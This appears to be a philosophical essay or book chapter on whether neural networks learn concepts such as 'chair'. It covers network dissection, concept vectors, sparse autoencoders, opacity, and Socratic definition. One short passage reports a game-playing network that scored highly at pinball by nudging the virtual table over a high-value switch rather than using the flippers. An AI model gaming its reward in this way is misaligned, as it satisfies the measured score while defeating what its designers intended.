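A trained classifier differs from the rock because its outputs depend on the photographs in the right way. But the same problem arises for the claim that some pattern of activity inside the classifier stands for chairs, because with enough freedom to choose the mapping, one could find such a pattern in almost any network.

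### Two conditions for a chair unit

Freiesleben proposes a stricter test. Part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept;
- functional role: removing or altering the part removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction.

He means representation in the way a scientific model represents something. In Newton's theory of gravity, for example, the variable m represents mass, because a larger m makes the theory predict a stronger pull. A network could therefore pass this test without having a concept in Brandom's or Evans's sense, and one of Boge's functional concept proxies could pass it too.

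The test is too easy for an ordinary chair classifier. Its final score for "chair" is high when the picture contains a chair, and changing the score changes the verdict. Every accurate chair classifier meets both conditions this way, so meeting them with the final score shows only that the classifier is accurate. The test is more informative when applied to a unit in the middle of a network, especially one with no label for chairs.

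Suppose a unit in a network that labels rooms is active whenever there is a chair. If later layers give its output a weight of zero, it meets the coactivation condition but has no functional role. Another unit might be essential for recognising dining rooms but respond to tablecloths instead of chairs. The network might also have two units that detect chairs and need only one of them. Switching off either one alone then changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Freiesleben's definition allows for this because a part can be a combination of units.

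### Looking for chairs in networks that label rooms

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues examined a network trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named only the scenes. For each unit, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most and asked online workers what the regions had in common. In a late layer of 256 units, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with different lamp units responding most strongly to different types of lamp. Another 115 units did not detect objects.

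The network had mostly learned objects that help tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative, but at only 0.54 with how often the object appeared in photographs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' descriptions with a measurement. They used photographs in which people had marked the outlines of objects, parts and materials. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its activity was in the top 0.5% across all the photographs, and compared these with the places marked as, say, "chair":

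overlap = (area both highlighted and marked "chair") ÷ (area highlighted, marked "chair", or both)

"Network Dissection" compared the image regions where each unit was most active with the regions people had marked as showing each concept. It labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped most, and counted it as a detector for that concept if the overlap (intersection over union) was above 0.04. A later version of the method highlights the regions where the unit's activation is in its top 1%.

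Suppose chairs cover 2% of the total area of the photographs and a unit highlights 1%. Even if all the highlighted area is on chairs, the overlap is only 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If half of it is on chairs, the overlap is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. At the cut-off of 0.04, only about 12% of the highlighted area is on chairs, though this is still about six times what chance would give.

Freiesleben finds the published numbers unimpressive because the best examples reach an overlap of only about 0.3 and the cut-off is very low. The first complaint seems too harsh, because an overlap of 0.3 doesn't mean that the unit is right 30% of the time. In the example, about 69% of the highlighted area would be on chairs. The second is fair. Bau and colleagues say that changing the cut-off hardly affects how networks rank, but that doesn't justify calling a unit a chair detector when most of what it highlights isn't a chair.

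Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the updated method to a network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected aeroplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar". Its overlap with aeroplanes was 0.09, but it was still a fairly good detector. When the researchers used its activity to separate airliners and warplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs, its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

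They also found chair units in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. Many units in one of its middle layers matched "chair", and the matches included kitchen stools of various colours and shapes. Such a match meets only the coactivation condition. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *GAN Dissection* that a unit's activity can correlate with an object in the picture without causing the object to appear. This is why they switched units off in the experiment Boge discusses.

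Bau and colleagues switched off some units in the network that labels scenes and measured how well it could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units switched off, out of 512 | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% |
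| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units barely reduced the network's accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The results for other scenes were similar. The drops in accuracy for individual scenes are much larger than the average drop of about 8% per class that Freiesleben cites from a 2018 study by Zhou and others, which also removed units.

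However, the researchers chose the 20 units because they mattered for ski resorts, not because they all matched one concept. Their result shows that the network relies mostly on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts, but it doesn't isolate the role of snow. To show that a network uses chairs to recognise dining rooms, someone would have to choose units because they match chairs, switch them off together, and find that chairs no longer made the network more likely to answer "dining room" while tables still did.

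*Throwing light on black boxes* (López-Rubio, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind on a network that generates images of conference rooms. About 20 of 512 units were responsible for curtains, and switching them off one by one gradually removed the curtains. But switching off chair units often failed to remove all the chairs. Perhaps the researchers hadn't found every unit that helps to draw chairs, or perhaps later layers added chairs because the rest of the picture looked like a conference room. Either way, something else in the network also helps to produce chairs, so the chair units they found play only part of the role that Freiesleben's test requires.

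### From units to directions

Bau and colleagues tested whether people find chair units only because they search through so many units. They rotated a layer of 256 units, replacing each one with a random mixture of them all. The new units matched 80% fewer concepts, so the original units matched more concepts than arbitrary combinations would be expected to.

A small change to the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so two networks can have the same decision function even though only one has a unit for chairs. In the rotated network, a chair corresponds to a combination of activity across many units. If each unit is one dimension of a space, this combination is a direction in that space.

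Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 as a way to find such directions. For chairs, a researcher collects photographs of chairs and random photographs without chairs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity in one layer. A simple program then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of recordings. The concept vector is the arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the chairs.

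The researcher can then test whether moving the layer's activity for a photograph slightly along the arrow raises the score for "dining room". Suppose the layer has just two units and the arrow is (0.6, 0.8). If the dining-room score rises by 2 for each extra unit of activity in the first and falls by 1 for each extra unit in the second, a step along the arrow changes the score by 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Making the activity more chair-like therefore raises the dining-room score for this photograph. Repeating the calculation for many photographs of dining rooms shows how consistent the effect is.

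Freiesleben takes results from this method as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. One network, for example, used the colour red to recognise fire engines. But he warns that the examples may not pick out a single concept. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the arrow for "basketball" may really be an arrow for "orange". Similarly, if all the chairs are in rooms with wooden floors, the arrow for "chair" may partly point to floors.

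One limitation of the method is that it finds only the concepts that someone thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to describe the activity of the first one using a large dictionary of directions:

activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate description but penalises using many directions at once, so almost all the f's are zero for any given input. The dictionary of directions can have far more entries than the layer has units. Researchers then try to name a direction by looking at the inputs for which it is strongly present. They found Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way.

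A sparse autoencoder shows that a few directions from a dictionary can approximately describe the network's activity, but not that the network uses those directions. Anthropic's experiment of forcing the bridge feature to a high value was important because it tested whether the network used that feature.

In 2025, Thomas Fel and colleagues published *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs. They used a sparse autoencoder to build a dictionary of 32,000 features and examined which were useful for different tasks. Some of the features useful for classifying objects, which they called "Elsewhere" features, were active everywhere in the picture except on the object. An "Elsewhere" feature for chairs would be active on the wall and floor of a room with a chair in it, but not on the chair itself.

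Network dissection would not identify this as a chair feature, because it would barely overlap with chairs. But it could still be excellent evidence that a chair is present. It could also meet the coactivation condition, which only requires a part to be active when a chair is present, wherever in the picture that activity occurs. A researcher might easily label it a background feature. Whether it is a feature for chairs depends on how its activity changes when someone removes the chair from the picture.

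Fel and colleagues also found signs that a list of separate directions is too simple a description of DINOv2. They suggest that the activity for each patch of a picture combines mixtures of typical cases, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. If they are right, a concept is more like a region than a direction, and this view is closer to Buckner's account of general ideas.

### Who decides that it is a chair?

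In *Zoom In* (2020), the best-known case for meaningful units, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that many units in vision networks detect something people can understand, and that the connections between units show how the network builds complicated features from simple ones. In their example, units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a later unit that detects cars by responding when these parts are in the right arrangement. A chair detector might combine legs, a seat and a back in the same way.

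However, Olah and colleagues also found units that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They suggested that this lets networks store more features than they have units. If so, we can't always identify a network's concepts by looking at individual units, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

López-Rubio draws a bolder conclusion from the object detectors in scene networks. He argues that because nobody gave the networks labels for chairs or tables, these categories must be present in the pictures themselves, and people only recognise and name them afterwards. By a category he means a class of visual patterns, so he isn't claiming that the networks have full concepts.

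He is right that the researchers didn't supply the category directly. But people had already made chairs easy to find. They build chairs to similar designs and put them around tables, and they chose to photograph dining rooms and label the photographs as such. A network that uses chairs to classify these photographs has found a real pattern in them. This doesn't show that the pattern would exist without human purposes, as a similar pattern for trees might.

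It is also hard to be sure that the network has found the same category that people use. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that deciding what a unit detects always takes human interpretation. Network dissection can only choose the best match from a fixed list of descriptions, which may not include the right one. Having people inspect the highlighted regions doesn't solve the problem, because one region can fit several descriptions. Räz suggests that the network may "see" a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane.

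A supposed chair unit might likewise respond to thin upright posts that reach the floor beside a table. In ordinary photographs of dining rooms, these posts would nearly always be chair legs, so both descriptions of the unit would fit equally well. This is the same problem as with hearts and kidneys, but here an experimenter can often make progress, for example by generating pictures of chairs on solid bases and of posts without seats, and seeing which ones activate the unit. Räz recommends using artificial pictures and combining several methods. He still thinks the existing evidence shows that networks learn real connections between concepts, such as between aeroplanes and hangars.

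Freiesleben accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts but denies that they store them in single units. He notes that up to 37 different units in one network matched "aeroplane". He also cites work by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained a network in a way that discouraged its units from responding selectively to one class. This didn't harm the network's accuracy and sometimes improved it, so a network doesn't need specialised units to classify well. Freiesleben says he would change his mind if someone found individual units that respond to human concepts and showed that removing those units stops the concepts from playing a role in the prediction.

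The evidence about chairs supports him on single units. But implementing a concept doesn't require the concept to be in one place, just as having the concept of a chair doesn't require a person to have a single neuron for it. A group of units or a direction could meet both of his conditions.

### One skull, two networks

This work is necessary because a network's behaviour does not determine what is inside it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) demonstrates this with small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, and repeating this for every position produces the whole picture.

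Some of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from those drawn by slightly different networks. The program made random changes to the networks that drew the chosen pictures, and visitors chose again. After many rounds, one line of networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull, and it drew practically the same picture.

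They compared the two networks by drawing the activity of each internal unit as a picture and by changing one weight at a time. In the network from Picbreeder, the units showed orderly parts of the design, and single weights controlled meaningful changes, such as opening and closing the skull's mouth or making an eye wink. In the network trained in the ordinary way, the units showed irregular patches, and changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made little sense.

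Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent, such as the mouth and an eye, change together.

Two chair classifiers could differ in the same way while agreeing about every photograph. One might have an internal state for the backrest that could change independently, while the other had many fragments, each useful for a few kinds of chair. Only the first would clearly contain something that plays the role of the concept of a backrest. This makes it hard to infer from a network's accuracy that it implements a concept. The fragments might also work less well on a new kind of chair, even though the two classifiers had agreed until then.

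Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models have the same flaw, but the experiment doesn't show that large classifiers are fractured. Each of these networks drew only one picture, and the one trained in the ordinary way was never given a skull with its mouth open, so nothing in its training required it to represent the mouth separately. A classifier trained on millions of photographs is shown chairs with and without arms, in many colours and positions, and this variety may force it to separate some of these properties.

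### When the mapping does the work

Researchers who look for concepts in a network need a way to tell whether a concept they find was already there or was produced by their method. Eric Allen's *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) illustrates the difficulty. Allen proposes that a group of units denotes a property if a second model can learn to detect the property well enough from the activity of those units alone. He trained a small network to predict which piece an expert chess player would move, then trained other models to work out from the network's activity whether White had the stronger set of pieces.

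A simple linear model was right 77% of the time, and more powerful ones were right 81% of the time. Allen took this as a sign that the network had captured the property. But White had the advantage on 76% of the boards, so a model that always answered yes would have done almost as well as the linear one. The more powerful models did better, though it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the chess network. Its activity still contains a good deal of information about where the pieces are, and a powerful enough model can work out the advantage from that.

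In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) face a similar worry about a method that treats combinations of inputs as concepts. Suppose a network's chair score is 0 when it can see neither the seat nor the back, 1 when it can see only one of them, and 5 when it can see both. The seat and the back contribute 1 each, and their combination contributes the remaining 3. Such contributions add up to the score for any network, so being able to calculate them is no evidence that the network uses concepts.

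Li and Zhang therefore tested for properties that the arithmetic does not guarantee: whether a few combinations account for most of the score, whether the same ones recur across inputs and across separately trained networks, and whether they consistently favour the same label. The networks passed these tests in most of the tasks. An input typically had about 20 to 80 important combinations, and the rest had almost no effect. Li and Zhang also described cases in which a network is unlikely to learn combinations that recur.

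*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem also affects one of the strictest tests researchers use. In this test, they swap parts of a network's activity to check whether it implements a particular algorithm. The test develops Chalmers's idea that implementation depends on what would happen in other circumstances.

A simple algorithm for recognising dining rooms checks for a chair and a table, and outputs "dining room" if both are present. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher chooses one photograph with a table but no chair and another with a chair but no table. The researcher runs the network on the table photograph, but replaces the part of its activity that supposedly stands for "chair" with the same part of its activity on the chair photograph. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now output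 "dining room", although neither photograph shows one. The network's score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted result.

To make the swap, the researcher needs a mapping that picks out the "chair" part of the activity. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but the test's definition doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

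The reason is similar to the one in Allen's case. If a layer's activity differs for every photograph, it still carries the information needed to tell whether the photograph shows a chair and whether it shows a table. A complicated enough mapping can compute the answers, arrange them as the algorithm requires, and convert the result back into activity that makes the network give the predicted label. The network then passes even though the mapping computed the answers.

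Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were still random. The models couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Yet with powerful enough mappings, every swap had the result predicted by an algorithm for this task, so by this standard the models implemented the algorithm.

So Chalmers's reply does not solve Putnam's problem if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The claim that a network implements the concept of a chair is informative only if the complexity of the mapping is limited. For example, a researcher could use photographs of wooden chairs in kitchens to look for a single direction in the network's activations, then check that it also responds to office chairs and that removing it stops the network from using chairs as evidence for several kinds of room. Running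 the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the result came from the search itself.

Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose how complicated a mapping to allow. Linear mappings are simple and have worked well, but a network might represent chairs in a way that no linear mapping can find. If researchers allow more complicated mappings, they may seem to find a concept that the network doesn't have.

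## In what sense a learned concept is opaque

Anyone who has a copy of a trained network can print out every weight. ResNet-50, one of the networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested for texture preference, has about 25 million weights and labels a photograph by doing about four billion multiplications. Someone doing one multiplication a second by hand would need more than 120 years but would get the same label. Every step of the calculation can be inspected, and none involves chance. Yet people call such a network a black box, and some count this against the claim that it has learned a concept.

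Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, proposed a widely adopted definition of opacity in 2009. On his definition, a process is opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know everything about it that is relevant to what they are trying to find out. The same network can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. It can also be opaque to one person in several ways, because they might want to know several things about it.

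### Parts, workings and features

Suppose Minsky's chair recogniser is locked in a box, so that a visitor can see its verdicts but not the parts that produce them. Unlocking the box would solve this problem, as printing the weights would for a network. But a visitor who can look at every weight in a deep network may still not grasp how millions of them together turn a photograph into the verdict "chair".

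Now suppose the box is open but the labels on the recogniser's six inputs have worn off. The visitor can see that the machine adds six numbers and compares the total with 5, so they understand how it works. But they don't know that the inputs detect legs, a seat and a back, so they can't tell which features of an object the machine is responding to.

It is also possible to know what a classifier relies on without following its arithmetic. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that theirs told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

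Boge makes a similar distinction between how a network learned and what it learned. He argues that these are separate problems because researchers can make progress on one while ignoring the other. In one study he discusses, researchers measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and about the right answer during training. The inputs were dots on a sphere, and it didn't matter what they stood for, so the study could only help explain how networks learn.

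Boge's other example, from particle physics, tests a network without looking inside it. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that had produced a new particle, then removed one physical quantity at a time from the data by reweighting it. The same method would work for chairs. Suppose 80 out of 100 chairs are brown, but only 20 out of 100 lamps. If each brown chair has a weight of 1/80 and every other chair 1/20, while each brown lamp has a weight of 1/20 and every other lamp 1/80, then brown objects make up half of each group's total weight and colour no longer helps to tell chairs from lamps. If a classifier's accuracy falls to chance on the reweighted collection, the classifier was relying on colour or on something closely tied to it.

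When Chang and colleagues removed the new particle's mass in this way, the network did no better than chance. In a second version of the simulation, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons fly apart to get the same result. They learned which quantities the network depended on without interpreting any of its weights.

Others divide the subject differently. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, separates opacity about training from opacity about how a trained network gets from an input to an output, and points out that people commonly attribute the latter to other learning methods as well. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, distinguish three kinds:

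- access opacity: someone can't find out or follow how the system is built and how it works, perhaps because a company keeps it secret, because they lack the training or because it is too complex;
- semantic opacity: they can't attach a meaning to the information the system stores or to the steps it takes;
- link opacity: the system tells them too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the thing it predicts.

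Facchini and Termine stress that opacity depends on what someone wants to know. Computer scientists usually regard a decision tree, a chart of simple questions, as transparent. But a molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find the tree as opaque as a deep network, because neither describes the mechanism.

Someone who asks whether a network has learned the concept of a chair mainly wants to know what the network picks out, which might be chairs, wooden floors or a pattern left by a studio's camera. The weights determine the answer, but nobody can find it by reading them, which is why a printout of the weights satisfies few people.

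### People can't say how they do it either

According to the parity argument, opacity counts against a network's concept only if it also counts against ours. People can't easily say how they recognise a table, yet nobody concludes that they lack the concept. Valiant thought it would be especially significant if machines could learn such skills, because people find them hard to explain. *Deep learning and ignorance*, a column in KMWorld, quotes a similar remark by the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who replied to an article about inscrutable networks by saying that he doesn't know how he catches a ball.

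The argument counts against the view that a system has a concept only if someone can read the procedure it uses. In one respect the network is easier to read than a person, since nobody can print out the connections in a living human brain. But the argument only removes an objection. It doesn't show that the network has the concept of a chair, since many unreadable things have no concepts.

One reply is that people can tell each other a lot about their verdicts even though they can't describe the procedure behind them. Suppose two people disagree about whether an ottoman is a chair, and one says it isn't because it has no back. Both know what a back is, so the other now knows which feature the verdict depends on. People also accept correction. Someone who has called a small plant stand a stool may change their mind when told that the top is thin glass, and will probably be more careful about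 the next glass-topped object they see.

If an ordinary classifier mistakes plant stands for chairs, its builders can't correct it with a remark about glass. They have to collect labelled pictures of plant stands, retrain it and check that it still recognises glass chairs.

These replies describe features of the object. Someone who says that the ottoman has no back reveals nothing about how their brain recognised it. The parity argument therefore succeeds against the complaint that nobody can follow the network's procedure. It is less convincing against the complaint that nobody knows what the network is responding to, because people can often say what they themselves are responding to.

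However, people may be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible reason for it, as an observer would, rather than by observing their own thinking.

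Zerilli and colleagues argued in a 2019 paper that critics apply a double standard if they demand a complete account of how an algorithm reached a decision but accept a judge's or doctor's stated reasons, which leave out most of what went on in that person's head.

The stockings were an unusual case because there was no difference between them for a shopper to find. With the ottoman, someone can attach a back and see whether the person now calls it a chair. If they do, they were right about the feature, whether or not they had any insight into their own minds. An experimenter can test a classifier in the same way by adding a back to the picture. So people can suggest, in words that others understand, which change to try, but the suggestion needs testing in either case.

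Language models that accept pictures can also make such suggestions, so this difference between people and networks applies mainly to pure classifiers. Boge was sceptical of the reasons that a Google language model, PaLM, gave for its answers in 2022, because the successful examples might have been hand-picked. Models have improved a great deal since, but a newer model's fluent reasons still need the same test as a person's.

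### When people have no word for it

The parity argument assumes that people could at least name the feature if they found it, but they might not be able to, which is Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" problem.

Researchers use the name Clever Hans for networks that rely on shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. In one of Boge's examples, a network got higher scores than people at a pinball video game while hardly using the flippers. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over a switch worth many points. A real pinball machine would have detected the tilting and ended the turn.

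An Actually Smart Hans would also respond to a feature that people had missed, but the feature would be real, and predictions based on it would stay correct in new cases. Boge thinks this could happen when a feature is hard to notice, occurs throughout a large and complicated set of data, and is useful for prediction. Scientists would then see the predictions come true without having the concepts to understand why.

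Iten and colleagues (2020) built a network called SciNet that had to compress a record of a swinging pendulum into three numbers and then predict its later positions from them. One number tracked how quickly the swings died away, another tracked the strength of the force pulling the pendulum back, and the third hardly varied. The researchers could tell this by plotting the numbers against the two constants in the textbook equation. If nobody had known the equation, the numbers would have been hard to interpret, because the researchers would not have known what to compare them with.

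Boge argues that functional concept proxies, his stand-ins for concepts, are enough to cause this problem. He thinks the problem is worse if networks have only proxies, because a system with real concepts could probably help teach people what it had found.

His examples are better evidence that the problem is possible than that it has already happened, because the researchers in the pendulum and particle studies already had the concepts. The network AlphaFold2 is a better candidate for an actual case. In a 2020 contest, it predicted two thirds of the test proteins' structures to within the accuracy of experiments. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, who wrote earlier that year that AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict structures but hadn't directly increased their understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

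It isn't clear that opacity is to blame for this. In a later text about AlphaFold2, Boge discusses Emily Sullivan's view that the main obstacle to understanding is uncertainty about how a model connects to scientific evidence, and replies that this view doesn't go far enough. If Sullivan is right, biologists mainly need more evidence linking the model to real proteins, whereas Boge's view implies that they may also need new concepts before they can tell which experiments to do.

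People sometimes develop new concepts to explain a successful formula. The Rydberg formula gave the positions of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum long before anyone could explain them, and Niels Bohr later said it had greatly influenced his model of the atom. This gives some reason for hope, but the Rydberg formula has one adjustable constant and fits on a single line, so a physicist could keep all of it in mind while thinking about what it meant.

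### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, every day, but they did not know that these photographs showed whether the patient was a man or a woman. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could predict a patient's sex from them with an area under the curve of 0.97. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, the network would correctly identify which was which 97% of the time.

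This looked like a real case of Boge's problem, since the network was using something that experts had overlooked. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues published an attempt in *PNAS Nexus* to find out what it was. They proceeded in several steps:

1. They trained a network of their own to tell male from female eyes.
2. They studied images that highlighted the regions behind its verdicts, and wrote down 14 guesses about how the eyes might differ.
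3. They measured these 14 properties in a separate set of photographs, and found significant differences in nine.
4. They measured those nine again in another new set, and five differences held up.

In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points. They also covered more of the upper retina on the side nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

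The last round of measurement was important because, even if there were no real differences, 14 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about half the time. Five false positives would be much less likely to survive two rounds.

Delavari and colleagues then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance or a group of non-experts. Afterwards they did significantly better.

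Duede (2022) argues that philosophers are too pessimistic about opaque networks because they overlook how scientists use them. He relies on an old distinction between how someone comes to think of a hypothesis and what justifies believing it. The retina study fits this distinction well. The network suggested where to look, but the evidence that men's and women's eyes differ comes from measuring blood vessels, and it would be just as good if the idea had come from somewhere else.

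For the same reason, the measurements don't show what the network uses. It might rely on the five differences, on others that nobody has thought of, or on both. To find out, someone could alter the vessels in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changed, or remove the information by reweighting, as the physicists did. Even if the network does use the vessels, that wouldn't explain why men's are longer, so what Facchini and Termine call link opacity would remain.

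Still, the study removed some of the opacity. Doctors now have a description of features that they had not known were related to sex. They didn't need a new concept, because they could already describe these features in familiar terms such as "longer blood vessels". So the case is less like Boge's problem than it first appeared, at least for the features that the researchers found.

### Teaching grandmasters by example

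AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and to teach them to grandmasters. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

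Schut and colleagues began by searching AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that might represent concepts. In one method, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse one it had considered, and looked for a direction that separated the two. But other attempts to find concepts inside networks have shown that a direction can separate a set of examples without representing a concept, so they put the candidates through two tests.

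The first test was whether a candidate concept could be taught. Schut and colleagues took a weaker version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, trained it on positions that strongly displayed the concept, and checked whether it then chose the stronger program's moves in other positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second test was whether the concept was new. They compared the patterns of activity that AlphaZero's games produced in the network with those that human games produced, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games captured it better. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so out of every 1,000, about 24 passed the first test and 17 passed both.

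Many of the candidates that failed the first test may not have been concepts at all, so their failure doesn't show that AlphaZero has a vast store of concepts that can't be taught.

Four grandmasters each tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally worked on new positions that involved the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often at the end than at the beginning. This is encouraging, but four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style.

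Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching by example avoids the need for a new language. The pupils learned from examples alone, as in Valiant's story of the robots and elephants, and no one had to state what AlphaZero's chosen positions had in common.

But a set of examples can fit several concepts. Räz raises this problem for researchers who look for concepts in networks, and it affects chess players too. One grandmaster might learn the idea of giving up a piece to restrict the enemy king, and another the idea of giving one up to control the centre. If both ideas led to the same moves in all the test positions, the scores wouldn't show that the players had learned different ideas, or which of the two, if either, AlphaZero uses.

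So the chess researchers mostly worked around the opacity, whereas the retina researchers removed part of it. The doctors can say what they are looking for, and someone who has never seen a retina could check their descriptions with a ruler. A grandmaster who now finds AlphaZero's move may be no more able than AlphaZero to say what the positions have in common. But the grandmasters can compare positions with one another, argue about what matters in them, and perhaps agree on a name for it.

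## Whether verdicts on cases can amount to a definition

Socrates would not have accepted a set of chess positions as an answer to what the positions have in common. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, he meets Euthyphro, a religious expert who is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a labourer who had killed one of the family's servants, thrown him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask what to do with him. The labourer died of cold and hunger before the messenger came back. Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, he answers that it is doing what he is doing now.

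Socrates replies that he asked for "the general idea which makes all pious things to be pious", not two or three examples. He wanted a standard he could measure anyone's actions against. Euthyphro then suggests that pious things are the ones the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so he and Euthyphro narrow the definition to the things that all the gods love. Socrates rejects this too, arguing that the gods love a pious act because it is pious, not the other way round. All the gods may love every pious act, but that doesn't explain what makes an act pious.

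Socrates would have the same complaint about a chair classifier that never made a mistake. It would label every chair correctly, but saying that chairs are the things it labels "chair" would not tell him what a chair is.

### Knowing without defining

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy. According to David Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (2004), Geach found two principles in the dialogues:

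- people don't know that they are applying a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it;
- giving examples is no way to find out what the word means.

Geach answered that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a definition. He said people can start an inquiry if they agree about most examples and look for a criterion that fits them, or if they agree on a criterion and apply it to a disputed example. If they agree on neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

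Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held these principles. In the *Laches* he seems to use examples, since he accepts that soldiers who stand their ground are brave and then asks what they share with other brave people. But Wolfsdorf argues that Socrates thought nobody could know whether an act was an instance of a virtue without knowing what the virtue was. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reproaches himself for calling parts of speeches beautiful when he can't say what beauty is. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) agrees that Plato gave definitions this priority, but argues that it is a harmless consequence of his theory of knowledge rather than a fallacy. If knowing something requires being able to explain it, people who can't define piety may still have true beliefs about which acts are pious, without knowing that they are.

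Wolfsdorf adds that Socrates was interested in virtue and not in words generally, so he may never have meant to deny that people know a chair when they see one. Geach is surely right about chairs, since a four-year-old can recognise one without being able to define it.

Geach said an inquiry could begin with agreement about most of the examples, and training a classifier also begins this way. Training then finds a criterion that fits the examples. Geach's two inquirers, however, expected to find a criterion they could read.

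### What people want a definition for

Socrates does give one definition of the sort he wants. An even number, he tells Euthyphro, is one that represents a figure with two equal sides. In modern terms, it is a whole number that is twice another whole number. Such a definition is useful in at least five ways:

- It fixes the extension, because it settles for every whole number whether the number is even.
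- It uses terms already understood, so someone who can double a number can learn from it what "even" means.
- It is short enough to survey, so a person can keep all of it in mind at once.
- It explains why a case qualifies. Fourteen is even because it is twice seven.
- It corrects mistaken verdicts. Someone who doubts that zero is even can see that zero is twice zero.

The weights of a trained classifier fix an extension, because they determine, for any grid of pixels, whether the network will label it "chair". But this is the extension of the network's own label. It contains pictures rather than furniture, including every picture of a garden table that the network mislabels "chair".

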